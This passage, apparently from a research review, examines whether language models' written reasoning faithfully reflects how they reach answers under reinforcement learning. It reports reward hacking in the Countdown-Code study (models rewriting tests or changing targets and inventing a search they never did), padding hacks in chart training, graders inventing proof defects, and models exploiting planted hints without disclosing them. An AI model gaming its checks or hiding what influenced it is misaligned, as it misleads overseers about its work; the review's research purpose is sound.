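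Rahman and colleagues call this property faithfulness. Their test checks whether the reasoning logically supports the answer, which is close to sufficiency. It does not show that the answer causally depends on the reasoning, because the team never altered the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. If the reasoning does not lead to the answer, the answer probably came from somewhere else, such as memory. A pass is much less informative, because the model may still have memorised the answer.

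There is little evidence that the judge is reliable. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of two other models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 and 0.65), but the team checked this on only sixteen responses. Those responses all came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although the main finding is about Llama.

In addition, support clearly separated the models only on mathematics. On science, nearly all of every model's correct answers had full support, and on the puzzles Llama did about as well as Qwen. The best predictor across all three subjects was the diversity score calculated only from responses with full support. But the researchers arrived at that combination after each measure had failed on its own, and they could test it on only two or three models per subject.

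### Full traces or finished solutions

Rahman and colleagues avoided the problems of comparing model families by running a controlled experiment on a single base model, Llama-3.2-3B. They further pretrained half of the copies on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then gave every copy supervised training on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or finished solutions as examples. All the traces ended in the correct answer.

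The team then applied reinforcement learning under each kind of weak supervision, with 70% of the labels wrong in the noisy setting. The table shows how performance on new problems changed.

| Further pretraining | Supervised examples | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Solutions | Flat or worse | Flat or worse | Flat or worse |
| No | Traces | Modest gain | No real gain | Modest gain |
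| Yes | Solutions | No real gain | Modest gain | No real gain |
| Yes | Traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model, included for comparison, stayed flat or got worse in all three settings.

The amount of training does not explain these results. The model given further pretraining and finished solutions had processed more than 52 billion extra tokens, but it made no real progress with eight problems or majority voting. The model given traces alone made progress in those settings after only about 1 billion. However, the traces contained nearly four times as many tokens as the solutions (about 1 billion against 0.27 billion), and the team did not test whether a larger set of solutions would have closed the gap.

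The paper calls the traces "necessary", which is slightly too strong for the noisy setting, because finished solutions combined with further pretraining also gave a modest gain there. Traces were not sufficient in that setting either, since they helped only when combined with the pretraining.

The finished solutions also contained reasons, so the presence of reasons alone does not explain why the traces helped. One published example asks for the limit of arcsin(3x)/(√(2 + x) − √2) as x approaches 0. The solution explains why direct substitution fails, rationalises the denominator, splits the expression into two limits and multiplies the results, 3 and 2√2, to get 6√2. A reader could check every step. The version with a trace puts a longer passage of informal working before this solution, starting with "Okay, so I need to find the limit". Something in the longer working therefore helped, possibly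 its length, its false starts and corrections, or the attempts made before committing to an answer, but the experiment does not show which.

Training on traces also increased the share of responses whose reasoning supported the answer, and the model with both traces and further pretraining had the highest share. Rahman and colleagues conclude that better-supported answers delayed saturation and so improved learning. The order of events is consistent with this, but the traces changed several things at once. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering may find it harder to memorise a link from problem to answer. In that case, the longer reasoning would have caused both the slower saturation and the better-supported answers.

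### When traces made little difference

Traces did not show the same advantage in the experiments on memes. Kmainasi and colleagues compared no supervised training with training on three kinds of examples, each adding something to the one before. The scores are F1 averaged equally over the labels. The top row's pre-reinforcement scores come from prompting the original model to reason step by step.

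| Supervised examples | English, before reinforcement | English, after | Arabic, before reinforcement | Arabic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Labels and explanations | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Detailed labels added | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning traces added | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Supervised examples of some kind clearly mattered, above all for the Arabic memes. Without them, the model labelled 70.9% of the Arabic memes correctly but had a very low F1. A model gets such a result if it almost never uses the two rare labels, which cover only 113 of the 1,134 test memes. Adding traces to the supervised examples improved the model before reinforcement. After reinforcement, it was only 0.01 ahead of a model trained on labels and explanations alone when tested on the English memes, and level with it on the Arabic ones.

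The reward may explain the difference from Rahman and colleagues' results. The memes came with thousands of correct labels, so the model did not need good reasoning habits to make up for a poor reward. Sorting memes into two or four classes may also take less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem.

The traces were also doubtful examples of reasoning, because GPT-4.1 wrote them after being given the correct label and, where available, a list of the propaganda techniques or types of attack in the meme. The prompt told it to reason independently, but it was still justifying a known answer. The other two sets of examples had nothing between the thinking tags, so the model being trained practised giving a label without reasoning first. That may have helped the reasoning shrink during reinforcement on the Arabic memes. Starting with traces slowed the shrinkage but did not stop it.

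Kmainasi and colleagues scored the final explanations by their similarity to reference texts, using METEOR, which compares words, and BERTScore, which compares meanings as represented by a language model. These scores can differ little between models whose F1 scores are far apart. On the Arabic memes, the model without supervised examples had an F1 of 0.33 and the best model trained on correct labels had 0.60, but the two models' BERTScores were 0.71 and 0.74, and their METEOR scores were 0.42 and 0.44.

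One of the published examples suggests why. In an Arabic meme, a son in an American flag headscarf tells his father that he is coming home. The model labelled it "not propaganda" before the majority-vote training and "propaganda" afterwards. Its two explanations describe the picture and translate the text in almost the same words. They differ mainly at the end, where the first describes the meme's "lighthearted tone" and the second describes its humour as a way to influence people. Most of the text would match a reference explanation written for either label.

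The model outputs the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot be faithful in the sense that the label depends on it. At best, the explanation can describe reasons the model used earlier, and similarity to another model's text is not evidence that it does.

### A few hacks among the examples

Developers usually select supervised examples by checking whether the final result is right, as DeepSeek did. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when that check has a loophole.

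The task is an arithmetic puzzle presented as a small programming job. The model receives one file with some numbers and a target, and another file with a test. It must combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target, using each number once, and return both files. Since it can edit both, it can also pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. A separate program checks the expression against the original puzzle, and any output that passes the test but fails this check counts as a hack.

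Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks, though nobody had asked for them. The model occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and the filter kept these hacks because it used the same test as the reward.

Eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters first trained by reinforcement alone, and only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six then trained on the o4-mini solutions and went through reinforcement again. They hardly ever hacked at the start of this second round, but several soon began to. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the hacking rate peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. These models had been solving puzzles properly and largely stopped doing so.

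Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To find out whether smaller models just needed more hacks, the team built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. With these, Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time, and a higher share of hacks only made it start sooner. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 45–52% with the others. (The 20% set needed 400 hacks, about twice as many as the original data contained, and the paper does not explain where the rest came from.)

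A set of examples that was 95% honest seems to have protected Qwen2.5-3B from hacking to some extent, since the instruction-tuned model had hacked about 60% of the time with reinforcement alone.

The examples may also have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as in some of o4-mini's hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, always changed the target. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. The examples are the most likely reason for this difference, but we can't be certain because the models also differ in size.

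On the same puzzle, the 7B model openly wrote that it would override the test. It justified this by claiming that an exhaustive search had failed, but the only calculation in its reasoning is 96 − 83 = 13, so the claim is a hallucinated rationale. The model could have picked up this habit from its examples, which contained summaries of o4-mini's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A summary can mention a long search without including it, and a model that imitates such summaries learns to mention searches it has not done.

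The tendency to hack carried over to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, the models were given a few of the tests. Among the solutions that passed those tests, the share that were hacks, such as a list of the expected outputs, rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Another language model identified the hacks, and its labels showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers.

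### Cleaning the examples or correcting the reward

Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the examples before supervised training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly hacked at all and solved about 78% of the puzzles properly, the best result of any method. They also tried two prompts that forbade changing the test. These reduced hacking, but the stricter one stopped the model from solving any puzzles.

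Reducing the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p between 0.25 and 0.75, worked better than the prompts. It brought hacking below 20% while honest performance continued to improve. In GRPO, however, the penalty makes a difference only when the hack's group also contains an honest solution. If one output in a group of eight is a hack and the other seven fail, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65 for any p below 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one honest solution, four hacks, three failures and p = 0.75, the hacks earn exactly the average reward, so training no longer favours them.

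Removing the hacks was easy because a program can check any solution to the puzzle exactly. No such program exists for rationales, so examples with invented reasons are much harder to filter out.

In *Be Faithful When Response*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to select examples whose answers depended causally on the reasoning. A vision-language model answered questions about diagrams, charts and textbook pictures, dividing its reasoning into units, such as an observation from the image or an inference. For each correct answer, the team removed one unit at a time and had the model answer again. They kept an example only if at least one removal made the answer wrong and a larger model gave the reasoning full marks for grounding, causality, consistency and overall faithfulness. Of about 122,000 examples with correct answers, 60,000 remained.

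An example can pass the removal test even if the observations from the image had no effect on the answer. One of the units contains the final derivation of the answer, and the example can pass if removing only that unit changes the result.

Training on 20,000 of the selected examples raised a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 79.0%, and reinforcement then added half a point. Reinforcement without the examples added only 0.2 points to the original model. Using all 60,000 examples brought no further improvement. But Gao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on examples that had correct answers but failed the removal test, so the gain could come from supervised training of any kind. They also write in their abstract that the method "reduces visually unsupported reasoning", but they report only accuracy and reward curves and did not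 repeat the removal test on the trained model.

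## Rewards that check the explanation: proof grades, charts and retrieved documents

Programs cannot check most explanations, but some tasks supply something to compare them with. A criticism of a proof can be compared with the proof, a reading of a chart with the chart's data, and a summary of a document with the document. Four groups of researchers have built such comparisons into the reward. All four describe their results as "faithful", but they mostly measured grounding, meaning whether the explanation agrees with the source material.

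### A grader that can invent errors

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct. Ten months later the company released a model trained to write proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) first trained a grader, then used its scores as the model's reward.

The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, one with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0. The grader reads a proof, describes any defects and gives a score of its own. Its first reward was

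reward = format × (1 − |grader's score − mathematician's score|)

where the format part is 1 if the output contains certain required phrases and 0 if not.

This formula does not depend on the defects the grader reports. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A grader that gives it 0.5 but reports a division by zero that never happens still earns the full reward. With only three possible scores, a grader can often give the right one without finding the actual problem, much as a moderation model can with two labels.

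Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, then checks whether each named defect exists and whether the defects justify the score. It learned this from critiques that mathematicians had rated. A critique gets 0 if all its defects are invented and 0.5 if only some are, or if the score doesn't match the defects. Otherwise it normally gets 1. The grader's new reward was

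reward = format × score agreement × critique quality

Because the parts are multiplied, a right score cannot make up for invented defects, as it could in Meta's weighted sum. For the proof that skips a case, and assuming the second model makes no mistakes, the rewards are:

| Critique of a proof worth 0.5 | First reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the skipped case, gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a division by zero, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
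| Names both, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing wrong, gives 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a grader judges that a proof may be flawed but can't locate the flaw, it gets the most reward under the first scheme by inventing one. Under the new reward, it does better to call the proof correct. Only the mathematician's score counts against a missed flaw, because the second model is instructed to accept any critique that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones.

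On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model, which had also supplied part of the reward, produced those quality ratings. It was trained on human ratings, which makes it a better judge than most, but Shao and colleagues do not report how mathematicians would have rated the critiques before and after.

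Accuracy did not change, although removing the invented defects should have improved it if they had been leading the grader to wrong scores. Perhaps the grader chooses a score more or less independently of the defects it lists, or perhaps the invented defects mostly accompanied scores that were already right. The team did not try deleting a defect from a critique and asking for the score again, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

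### Paying a model to admit its mistakes

The proof-writing model had a related fault. When it had to write a proof and grade it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made it add a self-assessment to every proof, with the reward

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score agreement × critique quality)

Here "score agreement" compares the model's own score with the grader's. If the grader gives the proof 0, correctly reporting a fatal flaw earns 0.24 and claiming the proof is perfect earns nothing. If the proof is worth 0.5, accurately reporting its flaws earns 0.62 in total, compared with 0.50 for claiming it is perfect. A complete proof that the model recognises as complete earns 1, so fixing a flaw still earns more than reporting it.

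Some of the evidence for this model comes from outside the training loop. The model used a great deal of computing to write proofs for recent competition problems, and mathematicians graded the best ones. They found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own proof.

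Other results depend on the team's own grader, including the finding that proofs improved when the model revised them repeatedly. In the last two rounds of training, people no longer supplied the grader's labels either. The program ran the grader many times on each new proof, checked the reported defects with further model calls, and gave the proof a 1 if those checks confirmed no defects. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

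A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it, so it hardly matters whether the text shows that process. It matters more for the critiques, because a developer who reads one wants to know why the grader gave that score.

### Eight points for a chart question

A model can get a chart question wrong by misreading a bar or miscalculating from the right values, and it can get one right by guessing. In *Chart-RVR*, a paper from the University of Virginia and Morgan Stanley, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to write out the chart type, the underlying data table and a series of steps before its answer. Their successor paper, *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), keeps the method and adds tests of the explanations.

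| Part of the reward | What earns it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Format | All the required tags | 1 |
| Length | 150 to 400 tokens | 1 |
| Answer | The right words, or a number within 5% | 1 |
| Chart type | The right type | 1 |
| Table | The share of correct headings plus the share of correct cells | 2 |
| Steps | Similarity to a reference explanation | 2 |

A right answer therefore earns one of the eight available points, not counting a small bonus for a machine-readable table. The team also changed GRPO to divide by the standard deviation only when it is greater than 1. This keeps trivial differences between outputs, such as slight changes in wording, from producing large advantages.

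A small language model turns each step into a vector, and the reward compares it with the vector for the matching step of the reference. The similarity is (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Unrelated text has a cosine of roughly 0, so it still earns about half the maximum score. The reward compares the first three steps one by one and the rest as a block. Such vectors mostly represent topic and wording, so "The green line stands at 14%" would probably score nearly as well as "The green line stands at 21%", though only one can be right. Sinha and colleagues themselves say in the 2025 paper that the reward makes the reasoning "stylistically follow" a set pattern.

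A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the reference explanations after being given the correct answers, so they justify a known answer, as GPT-4.1's traces did in the meme experiments. It also supplied the reference tables, which are probably reliable, since its readings of 200 charts agreed almost perfectly with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa 0.97).

### Newlines and staged rewards

The extra rewards introduced new hacks. According to the 2026 paper, the length reward led some models to pad their output with newline characters or repeat the same step several times. This happened mostly early in training, with small models that did not reliably write out their reasoning and were suddenly rewarded for writing a lot. Because padding earned the reward, a model that had learned it could collapse and never recover.

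The team responded with what it calls stacked rewards, which are given in stages. An output of 100 tokens earns half the length reward and one of 150 earns all of it, so that the model lengthens its explanations gradually. An output with more than five newlines in a row gets no length reward. The table reward also comes in stages, with 0.5 for a table that a program can read, another 0.5 if it contains the words "columns" and "rows", and the rest for the contents.

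These fixes address only particular symptoms. The newline rule does nothing about repeated steps, and a well-formed table with every entry wrong would earn a full point, the same as a right answer. That point soon stops affecting training, because the model will learn to include the two words in every output and GRPO rewards only differences within a group. Sinha and colleagues publish no comparison of runs with and without the stages, so it is unclear how much the stages helped.

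### Better answers from worse tables

The full reward clearly improved accuracy. ChartFC consists of yes-or-no questions, and EvoChart contains irregular real-world charts that were not used in training.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ChartQA | ChartFC | EvoChart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answer only | 82.0% | 74.4% | 48.7% |
| Untrained, with explanation | 73.1% | 69.2% | 29.6% |
| Supervised training | 83.1% | 77.3% | 46.1% |
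| Reward for answer, format and length | 76.7% | 58.6% | 38.9% |
| Chart type and table added | 81.8% | 63.9% | 51.7% |
| Steps added (Chart-RVR) | 84.6% | 77.6% | 53.4% |

The type and table rewards account for most of the gain on EvoChart, and the reward for steps accounts for most of the gain on ChartFC. These rewards give the small model access to the larger model's readings of the charts, which the answer-only reward does not. Supervised training also gave it that access but did worse on EvoChart. The advantage over supervised training held up on three different samples of training data.

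One would expect these answers to come from better tables. In the 2026 paper, table error is the share of missing headings plus the share of wrong cells, on a scale from 0 to 2. The hallucination rate is the share of numbers cited in the early steps that are not within 5% of any cell in the reference table.

| Dataset | Table error, untrained | Table error, Chart-RVR | Hallucination rate, untrained | Hallucination rate, Chart-RVR |
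|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| PlotQA | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| ChartFC | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| EvoChart | 0.99 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| ChartQAPro | 0.72 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Sinha and colleagues point out that Chart-RVR's tables for EvoChart have slightly fewer errors than the supervised model's (1.22 against 1.28). But on four of the five datasets, its tables have more errors than the untrained model's, even though training rewarded correct tables. Accuracy on EvoChart still rose from 29.6% to 53.4%. If the model worked out its answers from the table, worse tables should have made the answers worse. The comparison counts a cell that reads 21 as an error if the reference has 21.3, which could hide some improvement. Even so, the most natural reading is that the answers depend little on the tables.

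The hallucination rate, which was not part of the reward, is more encouraging. But it misses some errors, because a number counts as grounded if it appears anywhere in the table. One published question depends on which country's line was third-highest in 2012. The supervised model picked China instead of the United States and then used a value from China's line. If it read that value correctly, the value would count as grounded.

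GPT-4o also rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could check each step, with instructions not to judge whether the answer was right. The untrained model scored 2.41, and Chart-RVR scored 3.58 without the reward for steps and 4.36 with it. The reference explanations followed a template that separates gathering data from calculating, so a model rewarded for writing similar explanations should do well on this test whether or not its numbers are correct.

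A further test, close to sufficiency, measures how much an explanation raises the log-probability that a larger model, the reader, gives the right answer when it can also see the chart. On EvoChart, the untrained model's explanations lowered it by 9.13, so they badly misled the reader, while Chart-RVR's raised it by only 0.02. On ChartQA, Chart-RVR's explanations lowered it by 4.3, more than the supervised model's did. The reader was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had also written the reference explanations and might favour text that resembles its own. With LLaVA-Next-72B as the reader, even the untrained model's explanations for EvoChart helped (+0.16, against +0.23 for Chart-RVR). Sinha and colleagues say the results for the two readers show identical trends, which is hard to reconcile with the untrained model's EvoChart explanations harming one reader's predictions and helping the other's.

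None of these tests changes an entry in the model's table to see whether the answer changes with it. The team leaves a related experiment, repairing errors in the written reasoning, to future work. Its published examples give some reason to doubt the written reasoning. The template for the reference explanations ended with an instruction to verify the answer "for no hallucinations", and the supervised model copied those words as its last step before naming the wrong country as the largest refiner of indium. Chart-RVR read a G7 inflation figure as 6% when the correct value was 5%, then wrote that it had verified the 6%.

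### Agreeing with a document without needing it

Suppose a language model is asked what year the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died. One document names Freddie Mercury as the writer, and another gives the year of his death as 1991. If the model answers 1991 and cites both documents, its explanation is grounded. But the model may well have learned both facts in training, so the documents may have made no difference to the answer.

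Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, worked with Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement to search Wikipedia, if necessary several times, before it answers. The team, mostly at Amazon, divides faithfulness into three parts:

- Think-search faithfulness means that a search query follows from the thought before it.
- Information-think faithfulness means that the next thought makes proper use of the retrieved text.
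- Think-answer faithfulness means that the last thought supports the answer.

The team's own model, VERITAS-R1, trains with the reward

reward = exact match + 0.05 × information-think + 0.02 × think-answer

The weight for searches is zero because existing models did well on that part. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the verdicts of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges the information-think part. The think-answer part only checks whether the answer appears word for word in the last thought, so "It must be 1991" would pass if the answer were 1991.

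| Reward | Right answers | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Answer and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Answer and information-think | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Answer and think-answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| All three (VERITAS-R1) | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

These are averages over seven question sets. The two measures rose by 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points over Search-R1, which Xu and colleagues report as relative gains of about 14% and 7.7%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, the information-think score stayed low, rising only from 0.349 to 0.356.

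Training with a format reward led the model to retrieve a passage, ignore it and search again until it ran out of turns. In one example, its last reasoning step was a plan to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and it then answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". The answer is correct, but nothing in that step supports it. Average accuracy was slightly higher than with the answer-only reward, so someone looking only at accuracy would have preferred this model.

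The 14% gain was measured with the same 14-billion-parameter judge that supplied the training reward. Xu and colleagues say that they designed their evaluation to avoid this circularity by using a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they used it for their earlier survey of existing models, not for the VERITAS-R1 results. One author also labeled 100 examples, and the training judge agreed with 91 of the labels. Those examples came from Search-R1, before any model had trained against the judge, and a judge can become less reliable once a model has learned to get high scores from it.

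The third row of the table is better evidence. Rewarding only the information-think part raised the think-answer score as much as rewarding both parts did, even though that reward did not check whether the answer appeared in the last thought. The text match is also a fixed rule, so a model cannot raise its score through persuasive wording. But the gain may only reflect longer discussion of the documents, which makes a thought more likely to mention the answer.

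The timing of the reward also mattered. VERITAS-R1 rewards only correct answers for the first epoch, a full pass through the training data, then raises the other rewards to full strength over half an epoch. When the information-think reward applied from the start, the information-think score reached 0.766, but accuracy was 0.433 instead of 0.447. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking. But the model may equally have genuinely used its documents more and explored less, and its accuracy was still no lower than Search-R1's. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a judge that was not used in training.

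### Why guessing pays

A model that lacks the evidence should say so, but an answer-only reward gives it no reason to. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization*, make the argument with expected rewards. Suppose a question has an answer, and the model has a chance p of getting it right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else,

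expected reward for trying = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected reward for refusing = 0

Even a 10% chance is worth 0.1, so the model should always guess. A plausible explanation costs it nothing extra.

Their method, FaithRL, penalises wrong answers. Before training, the team measures how often the model answers correctly (x) and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining (y). A right answer then earns +y, a needless refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −x. Trying is worth py − (1 − p)x, which is positive only if

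p > x / (x + y)

On test questions from the dataset used for training, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B had an x of 0.541 and a y of 0.328. At those rates, it should answer only if it is at least 62% likely to be right. The threshold is 78% for Qwen2.5-7B, which made fewer mistakes before training. TruthRL, an earlier method, uses rewards of +1, 0 and −1, which put the threshold at 50% for every model. The table gives the expected reward for answering.

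| Chance of being right | Answer-only reward | TruthRL | FaithRL (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.45 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The argument applies only to questions that can be answered. In these experiments, some questions couldn't be answered because a necessary document was missing, and "I don't know" counted as the right answer to those. Even the ordinary reward can therefore teach some refusal. The results, averaged over three sets of questions, show both effects. The rate of needless refusals is 100% minus the other two percentages.

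| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong answer | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 62.3% | 30.4% | 7.3% |
| | Answer only | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
| | TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| | FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 67.8% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| | Answer only | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| | TruthRL | 82.2% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| | FaithRL | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |

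The answer-only reward nearly eliminated needless refusals, as the calculation predicts, but it also reduced wrong answers. FaithRL reduced wrong answers further with little loss of accuracy.

Gui and colleagues mainly report a combined score, the truthful helpfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus x/y times the share of wrong ones. Multiplied by y, this score equals the expected reward that FaithRL maximises. They prove this equivalence and present it as an advantage of the method. It does support the method's design, but it makes the score a circular test, because it judges methods trained on other rewards by FaithRL's objective. The separate percentages in the table give a fairer comparison.

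### Crediting each step separately

The other half of FaithRL addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in an output the same advantage. A verifier checks each step against a list of the facts needed to answer the question. In the best-performing version, if the output as a whole did well, supported steps keep their advantage and unsupported steps get zero. If the output did badly, only the unsupported steps are penalised.

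Suppose an output has three steps and the second is invented. If the answer is right and the advantage is +1, the steps get +1, 0 and +1. If the answer is wrong and the advantage is −1, they get 0, −1 and 0. Training therefore no longer reinforces an invented step when the answer is right, though it doesn't penalize the step either, and it doesn't penalize sound steps when the answer is wrong.

Checking the steps and adding the new penalties work best together. With Qwen, the check alone lowered correct answers from 82.8% to 77.8%, and the penalties alone lowered them to 79.8%. With the full method, they were 82.4%. It needs a list of the necessary facts for every training question, which few datasets provide.

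During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while the answer-only reward and TruthRL produced no meaningful change. The step check was built to increase this share, so the rise mainly confirms that the training worked as designed. In a more independent test on mathematics problems, another language model compared each sentence with a reference solution. On the school problems of GSM8K, Gui and colleagues report that faithfulness within correctly answered problems was 68.3%, against 52.3% for the answer-only reward. That figure seems to count steps that are both supported and part of a right answer, so the accompanying 14.6-point advantage in accuracy could account for most of the difference. Over the two mathematics sets, the share of supported steps rose by only 6.5%.

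A less prominent result points the other way. To check the assumptions behind their theory, Gui and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B judge Qwen's reasoning on 39,876 questions before and after training. The share of outputs that used all the necessary evidence rose from 26% to 39%, but the share in which every step was consistent with the documents fell from 36% to 26%. The paper does not comment on the drop. The judge's criterion may have differed from the verifier's, and a longer explanation has more chances to include a bad step.

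The same check shows that an explanation can agree with the evidence and still lead to a wrong answer. Before training, 27% of the outputs that used all the necessary evidence ended in a wrong answer, compared with 9% after training.

The questions with missing documents come closest to testing whether the models use their evidence. Removing a document and checking whether the answer changes tests whether the answer causally depends on the document, but not whether it depends on the written reasoning. A model that still answers 1991 without the document on Mercury's death is relying on memory, and FaithRL's reward penalises it. For two of the three test sets, however, the team created these questions itself and discarded any that Qwen2.5-7B could still answer in at least one of 32 attempts. This ensured that the remaining questions were unanswerable, but it also removed the cases where a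 model is most likely to know the answer already and cite the documents without using them.

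## Planted hints: whether models say what influenced them

The hint test measures how often a model's explanation mentions a hint that changed its answer. A researcher asks the model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one of the options, and keeps the cases where the hint changed the answer. The disclosure rate is the share of those cases in which the explanation mentions the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the explanations mention it, the rate is 25%.

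The hint can be a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", a black square next to one option, or a line of metadata that seems to leak the answer key. It usually points to a wrong answer, so a model that follows it probably didn't reach that answer by solving the problem.

### When a hint made the difference

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the hint. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 3/16 chance, or about 19%, of picking the hinted option when the hint is present and a different option when it is absent. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter check. It points the hint at one option, then at another, and counts the model as influenced only if its answer follows the hint both times. A random guesser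 would pass that check 1/16 of the time.

Even with many samples, some uncertainty remains about which answers the hint caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, work out how much. Let p₁ be the share of responses that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share that give it anyway. Then at least a fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the hinted answers are due to the hint. If D is the disclosure rate among all the hinted answers, the rate among those the hint really caused lies between

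(D + R − 1) / R and D / R

with the lower limit never below 0 and the upper never above 1.

Suppose 50 of 100 responses give the hinted answer with the hint and 20 of 100 give it without. Then R is 0.6, so the hint caused at least 30 of the 50. If 35 of the 50 explanations mention the hint, they might include all 30 of these, a rate of 100%. But up to 20 of the mentions could belong to answers the model would have given anyway, which leaves 15 of the 30, or 50%. The range from 50% to 100% disappears only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

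### Two places to look for the hint

A reasoning model's working text can differ from the answer the user sees. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts, but in 28.6% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer.

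That share was 38.7% when the hint appealed to a professor's authority and 62.7% when it came from improper access to information, such as a leaked answer key. A share could also be low because models mentioned the hint in neither place, but models that followed the professor's hint typically mentioned it in both.

Both comparisons rely on keyword searches, so they are likely to overstate how often models disclose the professor's influence. A model can mention him in passing, or note at the end that he agrees, without giving his opinion as a reason for its choice. Still, a developer who can read the working text would learn far more than someone who sees only the answer.

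*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, found that reasoning models' written reasoning also often omits hints that influenced their answers. Chua and Evans had found that reasoning models acknowledge hints more often than ordinary models do, though far from always.

Models seem no more likely to disclose a hint when it is planted in their own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text into models' reasoning reliably changed what they then wrote, but the models rarely mentioned the inserted text when asked to explain themselves. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, mentioned it in only 17.9% of cases when the text was extreme, and more often when it was plausible.

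### Teaching a model to admit it before it learns to cheat

Yanda Chen and colleagues also used hints to study reward hacking. They trained models with a faulty reward for giving the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints but seldom mentioned them.

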